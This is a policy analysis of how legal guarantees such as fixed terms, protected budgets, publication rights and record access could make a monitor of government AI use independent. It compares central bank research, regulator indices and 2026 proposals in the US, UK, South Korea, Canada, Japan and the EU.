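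The legal score and the turnover of governors were almost unrelated. In Argentina the governor had a legal term of four years, but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Argentine governors lasted about a year on average, although the country's legal score for the 1980s was above the median. Across all the countries, the length of the legal term explained very little of how long governors stayed.

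Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation as the share of money's value lost in a year, so if prices double, the loss is half. In industrial countries, the highest possible legal score was associated with a loss about six percentage points smaller than the lowest possible score. In developing countries, the legal score had no clear relation to inflation, but turnover did, with one extra change of governor every two years associated with an additional loss of about 14 points.

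In the industrial countries, the effect of central bank law on inflation came entirely from the rules that limited lending to the government. Rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who makes monetary policy and on the bank's objectives had no significant additional effect. This may be partly because lending to the government feeds inflation directly, but it is also consistent with the idea that a precise rule about a particular act is harder to evade than a general promise of independence. For a monitor of government AI power, the closest equivalents would be a fixed publication date and an automatic payment.

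Low turnover does not prove independence either. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that some governors in countries with very low turnover, including Britain and Norway, kept their jobs because they were fairly obedient.

### Scoring the American centre

Most of this research relies on an index that converts a statute into a numerical score. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) uses one of the best-known indices to compare agencies in 17 countries. Gilardi scores the answers to fixed questions about the law from 0, for full government control, to 1. He averages the scores within each group of questions, then averages the groups.

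The table applies a simplified version of Gilardi's questions to the US centre and, for comparison, to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It has seven questions in three groups: the body's head, its relations with the executive, and its money and organisation. It leaves out the questions about boards, because neither body has a board, and those about regulatory powers, which a monitor would not need.

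| Question | How to score it | US centre | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the head's term? | No fixed term 0; up to six years 0.5; longer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Can the head serve again? | Yes, or no fixed term 0; no 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On what grounds can the head lose office? | Any 0; only grounds unrelated to policy 0.5; none 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does the law call the body independent? | No 0; yes 1 | 0 | 1 |
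| Does it answer to the executive for its reports? | Yes 0; no 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who controls its budget? | Executive or legislature 0; a non-elected body 0.5; the body itself 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who decides its internal organisation? | Executive 0; shared 0.5; the body itself 1 | 0 | 1 |

The centre scores 0 in every group. The GAO's averages are 0.83 for the head, 1 for relations with the executive, and 0.5 for money and organisation, which gives an overall score of 0.78.

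Neither number would predict well how the body behaves in a crisis. The British institute would also score 0, yet in 2026 American officials stopped the centre's reports while the British prime minister asked for his institute's letter to be published. The two governments were equally free to act but wanted different things, so an index of legal rules could not have predicted which institute would be silenced.

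The overall score also depends on how much weight each question gets. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop criticised earlier indices and used data on 175 agencies to estimate how well each question separates agencies with strong guarantees from those with weak ones. Using their estimates to weight the seven questions raises the GAO's score to 0.89, but control of the budget then counts for less than 4 per cent of the total. Yet when the House Appropriations Committee turned against the GAO in 2025, it tried to cut the office's budget by almost half.

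A monitor's lowest mark is a better guide to its safety than its average, because a hostile government may need only one means of pressure. High marks can also mislead. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have scored very well on funding until its acting director declined to request any money.

The indices also leave out two of the protections a monitor needs most, the right to publish without permission and the right to see secret documents. The questions that Hanretty and Koop adapted from Gilardi cover appointments, reporting duties, money and staff, but neither of these rights. A regulator can manage without strong rights of this kind because it has other powers over the companies it regulates, while a monitor has little except its findings.

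### Do strong laws cause independence?

Even a strong correlation would not show that laws protect watchdogs. Governments that already respect watchdogs may be the ones that pass strong laws. If so, a less respectful government could copy the law and gain very little.

Evidence on European regulators suggests that this is not the main pattern. Gilardi and Maggetti report that formal independence is higher where a government faces fewer veto players and where power changes hands between parties with different aims. The median regulator scored below 0.3 in Germany and Austria, but above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Governments seem to write stronger guarantees when investors and other outsiders have more reason to doubt their promises. This could explain why Hanretty and Koop found almost no raw correlation. If strong laws are more common where politicians are more likely to interfere, a simple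 comparison will understate how much the laws help.

That reading depends on whether they measured the rule of law and the other background conditions well. They had only 17 countries, and they used each agency's legal score from one date to explain the careers of its heads over the agency's whole lifetime, although many of the statutes changed in the 1990s.

Cukierman and colleagues found that inflation and the turnover of central bank governors influenced each other. Frequent changes of governor in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted more changes of governor. The researchers thought inflation was less likely to affect the banks' legal charters because legislatures seldom amend them. *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate* (2022) tracks changes in the law over time and treats them as partly a response to events. Its preliminary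 results still indicate that legal independence lowers inflation in both developing and advanced countries.

A court ruling offers a cleaner test, because the government did not choose the change in the law. When Donald Trump first took office in 2017, the president could remove the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for cause, and Barack Obama's appointee stayed for ten months. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. The next director left at Joe Biden's request on the day he became president, and Trump dismissed her successor within two weeks of returning to office. This pattern is what one would expect if the rule gave directors some protection, though one agency cannot settle the question and American politics also became more bitter over these years.

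Taken together, the evidence suggests that legal guarantees have a real but modest effect in countries where governments generally obey the courts.

### Why a monitor may get less protection than a regulator

Politicians often have their own reasons to respect a regulator's independence. They can blame it for unpopular decisions, as Hanretty and Koop point out, and its independence helps convince investors that the rules will not change after an election. A monitor of government AI power offers ministers neither benefit. They cannot blame it for a decision it has criticised, and investors are not asking for one. The same legal protections may therefore do less for a monitor than the effects measured for regulators suggest.

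A monitor's legal rights are hardest to enforce in a country where democracy is weakening, which is also where the monitor is needed most. A government that is taking control of the courts is weakening the institution that would enforce those rights. Hanretty and Koop cite research showing that regulators in Latin America are less independent on average than those in Western Europe, and they think the weaker rule of law there is a likely reason. A government with enough votes can also replace a protected watchdog by changing the constitution, as happened in Hungary.

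Legal guarantees may still be useful in such a country. Cukierman and colleagues begin their article with a children's story in which Frog tries to stop himself and Toad from eating cookies. He puts them in a box, ties it with string and leaves it on a high shelf, but at each step Toad points out that they could still get at them. Similarly, a statute cannot stop a determined government, but it adds steps that take time and that other people can see. If this gives a monitor extra months, it may be able to publish its findings while voters and judges can still act on them.

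### What an institute gains by staying inside government

The best argument against statutory independence is that an institute inside government can get a warning to the right people quickly. If testers discover that a new model can break into hospital networks, they may need to reach a minister and the intelligence agencies within hours. According to Transformer, the British institute feeds into other regulators' work and seems to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. Documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. Being close to government may also help abroad. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents.

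But being inside government did not give the US centre much influence. Transformer reports that the decision to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026 resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre's tests had little effect. The British institute's influence probably comes more from its funding, its staff and the interest of successive prime ministers than from its legal form.

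Independence would still have a drawback here, because officials speak more freely to a colleague than to someone who may publish what they say. An outside body with a legal right to documents can still miss the conversation that explains them. Losing that candour could be dangerous for a body that tests companies' models. It would matter less for a body that monitors government, because officials would be guarded with it whether it was inside or outside government.

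The second advantage is flexibility. An institute without a statute can take up a new subject without waiting for the legislature to amend an act. If asked for a statute, the legislature might also write a bad one or spend two years debating definitions.

An act can avoid most of this by describing the body's functions broadly and letting its head choose its subjects. Britain's auditor general, for example, did not need a new act to start examining government computer systems. Broad wording makes it easier for a government to claim that a new task falls within the body's functions, but that matters much less if the head, rather than a minister, interprets the wording from day to day. At the present institutes, ministers have this flexibility and can use it to follow the technology or to avoid an embarrassing subject.

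The third argument concerns democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government, and the legislature can make a minister explain what an institute has done. An official with a ten-year term and a guaranteed budget is much harder to hold to account, and Ennser-Jedenastik notes that several scholars expect independent agencies to weaken democratic accountability for this reason. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* accepts that coordination with the White House can make policy more consistent, but warns that it also ties regulators' decisions to changing political priorities.

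This objection is strong against an independent regulator that can fine a company or ban a product. It is weaker against a monitor that can only investigate and report, since elected politicians would still decide what to do about its findings. Ministerial control of such a monitor can even reduce accountability, because voters cannot judge a use of AI that a minister has kept secret.

Even so, a monitor would have some power, because its head could damage a minister by choosing one subject over another or by getting the facts wrong. Independence from ministers also does not make a body competent. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and practice, employed more than 2,500 people, and still failed to prevent the financial crisis. A monitor should therefore have to publish its methods, correct its errors, submit its accounts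 to an outside auditor and answer questions from a legislative committee, as long as none of these lets the government stop a report.

### Leaving the institute alone

A government could keep most of these advantages by leaving its AI institute as it is and having a separate body, protected by statute, monitor how the state buys and uses AI. The institute would continue to test companies' models, warn ministers and change its programme when the technology changed. Ministers would have less reason to distrust the institute, and its staff would not have to investigate the department that employs them.

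A new monitor would need a different mix of staff from the institute. To find out whether a ministry has handed decisions to an AI system, it needs auditors, lawyers and investigators at least as much as people who can test a frontier model. The shortage of experts is therefore a weaker objection to having two bodies than it seems, although governments already struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, and the monitor might hire its best people away from the institute.

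The monitor would still sometimes need technical tests, and it should not have to rely on the institute's goodwill to get them. A minister in charge of the institute who could refuse these requests would have a veto over part of the monitor's work. The law could require the institute to run a limited number of tests each year and hand over the full results, or give the monitor enough money to pay a university or private laboratory to run them.

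The monitor could be part of an existing organisation. Gilardi and Maggetti report that older agencies tend to be more independent in practice, perhaps because they have had time to build a reputation and gain allies, although Hanretty and Koop found no clear effect of age. A new unit inside an established national audit office would start with that office's legal protections and its standing with the legislature. It would also inherit the office's habits and limits, so in Britain Parliament would first have to widen the National Audit Office's remit.

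## Current bills and proposals, measured against these protections

Most current proposals in these six jurisdictions would put an existing institute into law or set up a new regulator for AI companies. None of the proposals seems designed to create a monitor of government AI power.

In the United States, four measures would establish the Commerce Department's centre in statute. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, described their bill in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, followed in April with the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte also sponsors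 the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a short bill that covers only the centre.

In Britain, a minister promised in 2024 to make the institute an arm's-length body, and two parliamentary committees asked for new statutory bodies in autumn 2026. ITIF has proposed an amendment to Article 12 of South Korea's AI act.

In the table, a dash means that published summaries of a proposal mention no rule on the point.

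| Proposal | Statute | Head | Money | Publication | Freedom from direction | Access to government records | Companies or state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (US) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Companies |
| American Leadership in AI Act (US) | Yes, for six years | NIST's director or a designee; no separate term | $10 million, for fiscal 2027 only | No right; scientific-integrity rules | Scientific-integrity rules only | None | Companies; a separate title covers federal agencies |
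| Great American AI Act (US draft) | Yes, for three years | The commerce secretary appoints; no term or removal rule | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Summaries of company audits | None | None | Companies |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (US) | Yes, for five years | The commerce secretary appoints; no term or removal rule | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | The director may publish evaluations | None | None | Companies |
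| Arm's-length plan (UK, 2024) | Promised | – | – | – | Some, depending on the legal form | – | Companies |
| Human rights committee's oversight body (UK) | Yes | – | – | – | "Independent", without details | – | Mainly companies |
| Business committee's regulator (UK) | Yes | – | – | – | Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable | – | Companies |
| ITIF's change to Article 12 (South Korea) | Amends an existing act | No change | No change | The institute would publish test findings | No change | No change | Mainly companies |

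### A statute with an expiry date

Any of the four American measures would reduce the centre's most basic weakness, its lack of a statutory basis. Howard Lutnick changed the centre's name and purpose in a press statement in 2025. If Congress had already written both into law, he would have needed a new act to change them.

The protection is stronger in the AI Security and Innovation Act, under which the director "shall" carry out a list of duties. Lieu's bill mostly lists activities that the centre's work "may include", so the centre's head could drop many of them.

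All three House texts also set an expiry date. If Trump signed the Great American AI Act in December 2026, the section on the centre would expire in December 2029, eleven months into the next president's term. The centre could stay open after that, because the commerce secretary could keep running it without a statute, as he does now. An expiry date is reasonable for a body that tests a fast-changing technology, since it makes Congress review the law. It would be dangerous for a body that monitors the government, because a majority loyal to the president could remove its legal protection by letting the law expire.

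The discussion draft would also move the centre out of NIST, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The director would then report directly to the commerce secretary, which looks like a promotion but would remove the buffer of a scientific agency with a reputation to protect.

### The director and the money

None of the House texts gives the centre's director a fixed term or limits dismissal. Both of Obernolte's measures give the commerce secretary three months to appoint a director, but the deadline seems to apply only to the first one, so the secretary could leave a later vacancy open indefinitely. Lieu's bill would make NIST's director, or someone the director designates, head of the centre, which would make Arvind Raman's temporary double role the normal arrangement. The Senate has to confirm NIST's director, so this would at least bring some outside scrutiny.

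After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to protect the director described in the discussion draft from removal without cause. The director would license and discipline the private organisations that audit AI developers, and would refer cases to the attorney general. A court would probably see all of this as executive power. The director in the AI Security and Innovation Act would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, so a rule allowing removal only for cause would be more likely to survive in court. Congress may have to choose between giving an American body power over companies and protecting its director from removal by the president.

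The authorised sums differ by a factor of ten. In June, Obernolte proposed an amendment in the House science committee to raise his bill's funding from $20 million a year to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on technical experts the centre could hire, which was 15 in the text of 16 June. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher budget but preferred to settle the amount later.

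Only the discussion draft really protects the budget. It would let the centre charge fees to auditors and large AI developers, keep the money in its own Treasury account and spend it "without further appropriation". But the draft says only that the director "may" charge fees, and the secretary could tell her not to because he or she can dismiss her. Russell Vought used the same kind of gap at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Fees from AI companies would also be a poor way to fund a monitor of government, because some of those companies sell to the departments it would examine.

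### Who could publish

The AI Security and Innovation Act comes closest to creating a right to publish. Its "Optional publication" clause lets the director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". If this had been law in June 2026, the officials who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing would have been overriding a choice Congress had given the director. She could have cited the act when she refused. But she would have had no protection if the secretary then dismissed her, and a more compliant director could lawfully publish nothing.

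Both of Obernolte's texts also forbid the centre to publish information a developer has provided, unless the developer consents. This clearly covers the developer's own documents. A developer might argue that it also covers the results of tests on a model it had lent to the centre, which would let it veto many reports.

Lieu's bill instead requires the centre to follow federal scientific-integrity policies, which go back to a 2007 act meant to stop agencies from suppressing or distorting their scientists' findings. Staff, outside researchers and members of the public could report breaches anonymously. These provisions would help an analyst whose manager had rewritten her results, but they would help less against the White House, because the principles behind the policies come from its own Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, is one of the two officials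 whom the commerce secretary reportedly invited to co-manage the centre.

No House text forbids anyone from instructing the centre. Both of Obernolte's measures require its director to consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others. They also include the director in White House discussions of AI policy and let her send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would suit a body that tests companies' models, and would prevent a repeat of 2026, when a security memo overlooked the centre. But consulting so many security officials would give them regular chances to steer the work.

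### Companies, not government departments

Under all four measures, the centre would mainly examine companies and foreign competitors. The discussion draft also shields the American government from some scrutiny.

The draft defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as an AI-run cyber attack. Developers would have to assess this risk, and auditors would check how well they managed it. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so developers would not have to assess the risks of lawful military use of their models.

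The exclusion also appears in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, where it makes sense because a state has little power to regulate the federal government. Congress does have that power, so the exclusion is less justified in a federal act. There is still some reason to keep private auditors away from military operations, but the executive's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what counted as lawful. Even without the exclusion, the definition would not cover a concentration of power, because a president can gain a great deal of power through AI without injuring anybody.

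The AI Security and Innovation Act would give slightly broader powers. Its director could choose to evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", which might include one that a federal department had bought. The director could test the model's behaviour but could not demand the department's instructions to it, its logs or its contract.

Two of the measures address government use of AI in other sections. The discussion draft would have the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, identify "risks and obstacles relating to artificial intelligence and Federal agencies". The word "obstacles" suggests that the sponsors want faster adoption as well as more care. Lieu's bill has a title on federal AI governance that covers agency AI officers and reports by the GAO. Both measures give work to the GAO, which already has strong protection against the president. If Congress wanted a monitor,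 it could make such a review a permanent duty of the GAO and give it a right to see how departments use their AI systems.

Two other House bills deal with security and incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The AI INSIGHT Act would help civilian agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, limit each agent's access and watch what it does. It is meant to keep attackers out, but a monitor could use the same records to find out which tasks officials had handed over to AI agents. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency to investigate major incidents, including those involving AI. The board could open a case only by majority vote, so members loyal to the government could block an awkward inquiry.

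### Where the American bills stand in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the four. The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress, with a unanimous vote in the House science committee. A substitute text before the committee, dated 22 June, kept the $20 million and the centre's new name.

Obernolte and Trahan seem to have introduced only part of their discussion draft. In July they turned its rules on audits and transparency reports into the FRONTIER Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported, and the House sent it to two committees. The full draft lacked important support from the start. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

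The midterm elections in November then gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from 3 January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse on that date, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. On 24 November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then. Its article, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), gives the same terms for the centre as the discussion draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte.

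Sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. In 2026 that bill was in trouble too. The House had passed its version, but in July a Senate vote to open debate on that chamber's version failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version included one proposal from the discussion draft, an extension until 2035 of the law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. By 1 December the best-known AI proposals for the final text were limits on chip exports. None of the four measures on the centre appears in these accounts of the defence bill, though negotiators could still add one.

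A bill to protect a monitor against the president would be harder to enact in the new Congress, because he could veto it. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Congress can create a committee without the president's signature, so Democrats could start there. Some have called for a joint committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a select committee on the subject, but incoming chairs of existing committees were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Democrats also plan to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. A committee with subpoena power could learn a good deal in two years. But the majority might lose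 interest once its party held the White House, and a department can fight a subpoena in court until the committee's term runs out.

### Britain's abandoned plan and its two committees

In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a forthcoming bill would make the institute an arm's-length body and turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. He said the change would give the institute independence to act in the interests of British citizens. The government never introduced the bill, and the institute remains part of a department.

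The plan might have achieved less than promised, because an arm's-length body can be an executive agency, which a minister can usually close. Kyle mainly wanted to strengthen the institute in its dealings with AI companies, and he did not propose that it examine ministers' own use of AI.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, came closer to that subject in September 2026. It asked for a single independent statutory oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The body would hear concerns about the use of AI, monitor harms and impose sanctions on AI providers. Most of this concerns companies, but the committee also wanted to ban inappropriate profiling and use of biometric data, and to make organisations disclose when an AI system significantly affects people. Police forces and welfare departments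 also profile people, use biometric data and run AI systems that significantly affect people, and British human rights law primarily binds public authorities.

The committee therefore had good reason to include the state, and a bill would have to include it explicitly. A body responsible for every company, hospital and police force could easily spend its time on consumer complaints. If ministers appointed its head and set its budget, they could also easily keep it busy with companies.

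In November the Commons' business committee made a narrower proposal in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the committee wanted a regulator separate from the institute, with the power to pause risky training, block a model's release and suspend a service. The institute would supply the evidence, the regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. This division is sensible for company products, because voters can hold ministers responsible for that decision. It could not work for monitoring government, because ministers would be setting the standard for their own conduct.

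The government had shown little enthusiasm for a bill even before that report. At the Labour Party's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a Politico event that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but has usually committed no crime.

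Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to models that companies build in Britain. A British ministry can buy an American model and use it in any way its contract and the law allow. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a formal reply to the business committee is due around January 2027.

### South Korea, Canada and Japan

ITIF wants South Korea's National Assembly to let the country's safety institute test deployed AI systems, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would replace a rule that triggers safety duties when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power. ITIF mainly wants lighter regulation based on how systems perform.

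The change could still give the public some information about the state, because ITIF wants tests in "high-impact" sectors, which could include some public decisions about citizens. The institute might then publish a finding that an official system wrongly refused benefits. But the minister could decline to run the institute, because ITIF does not propose to replace the word "may" in Article 12. ITIF also wants the government to demand less data from companies, which could leave testers without the records they need.

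Neither Canada nor Japan seems to have a bill that would establish its institute in law. The Japanese cabinet's plan to strengthen its institute concerns staff and budget more than legal form. Canada's last bill for a general AI law died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. The bill would have provided for only a weak AI and data commissioner, an official whom the minister could appoint from his own department. The commissioner would have had no authority over the federal government's own AI, because the bill did not apply to federal institutions.

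### What an independent EU body would need

The EU would need a regulation to create an independent AI body, and in most areas only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose one. The European Parliament can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. This is a serious obstacle to creating a body that would monitor the Commission, because the Commission would have to propose the law that put it under scrutiny.

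The *Meroni* case law limits the powers the new body could have. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. An Italian steel company, Meroni, challenged the charges they imposed. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy, because the Treaty had given that responsibility to the High Authority itself.

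The Court applied this more generously in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the agency could use it only when specific threats arose, had to consult other authorities first, and could impose only temporary measures. In 2024, however, the Court stressed the Commission's role in winding up the Spanish bank Banco Popular, holding that the scheme drawn up by the EU's bank resolution agency became binding only when the Commission endorsed it.

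An independent regulator of AI companies would therefore need detailed rules on when it could act. It could probably fine a developer for failing to hand over a required document, but the legislature would be safer requiring the Commission's approval for decisions on whether a model's benefits justify a risk to the whole of society. The Commission could then veto the most important decisions.

A body that only investigates and reports would largely avoid the *Meroni* limit, but it would still need a binding right to documents. A regulation could define that right precisely enough for a court to review, for instance by listing contracts, system logs and records of who approved each decision. The regulation could not cover the member states' intelligence services, because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the states.

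A separate agency would not by itself be independent of the Commission, because in the usual model for EU agencies the Commission draws up the shortlist for director and has seats on the management board. To make a monitor independent, a regulation would have to depart from that model, forbid instructions from any institution and give the monitor its own section of the EU budget.

The European Data Protection Supervisor already has that kind of separate budget and can fine EU institutions that break the AI Act. The legislature could extend his task beyond legal compliance to include how AI shifts decisions from many officials to a few. But this too would normally need a Commission proposal.

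The European Ombudsman offers an alternative that depends less on the Commission. The ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions, can open inquiries without a complaint, and publishes non-binding recommendations. Parliament elects the ombudsman without a Commission shortlist, and only the Court of Justice, at Parliament's request, can dismiss her early. The Treaty also lets Parliament propose legislation on the ombudsman's duties. Parliament must ask for the Commission's opinion and obtain the Council's consent, but the Commission cannot block the law by refusing to propose it.

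Parliament could use this procedure to give the ombudsman a specialist AI unit and stronger rights to inspect the systems that EU institutions use. The unit would have to stay within the ombudsman's Treaty task. It could investigate an official who let an AI system make a decision without proper review, but would have more difficulty with a lawful policy that gave the Commission's president too much power. The ombudsman's term is also renewable and ends with each Parliament, so she would be seeking re-election by politicians whose institution she might have to investigate.
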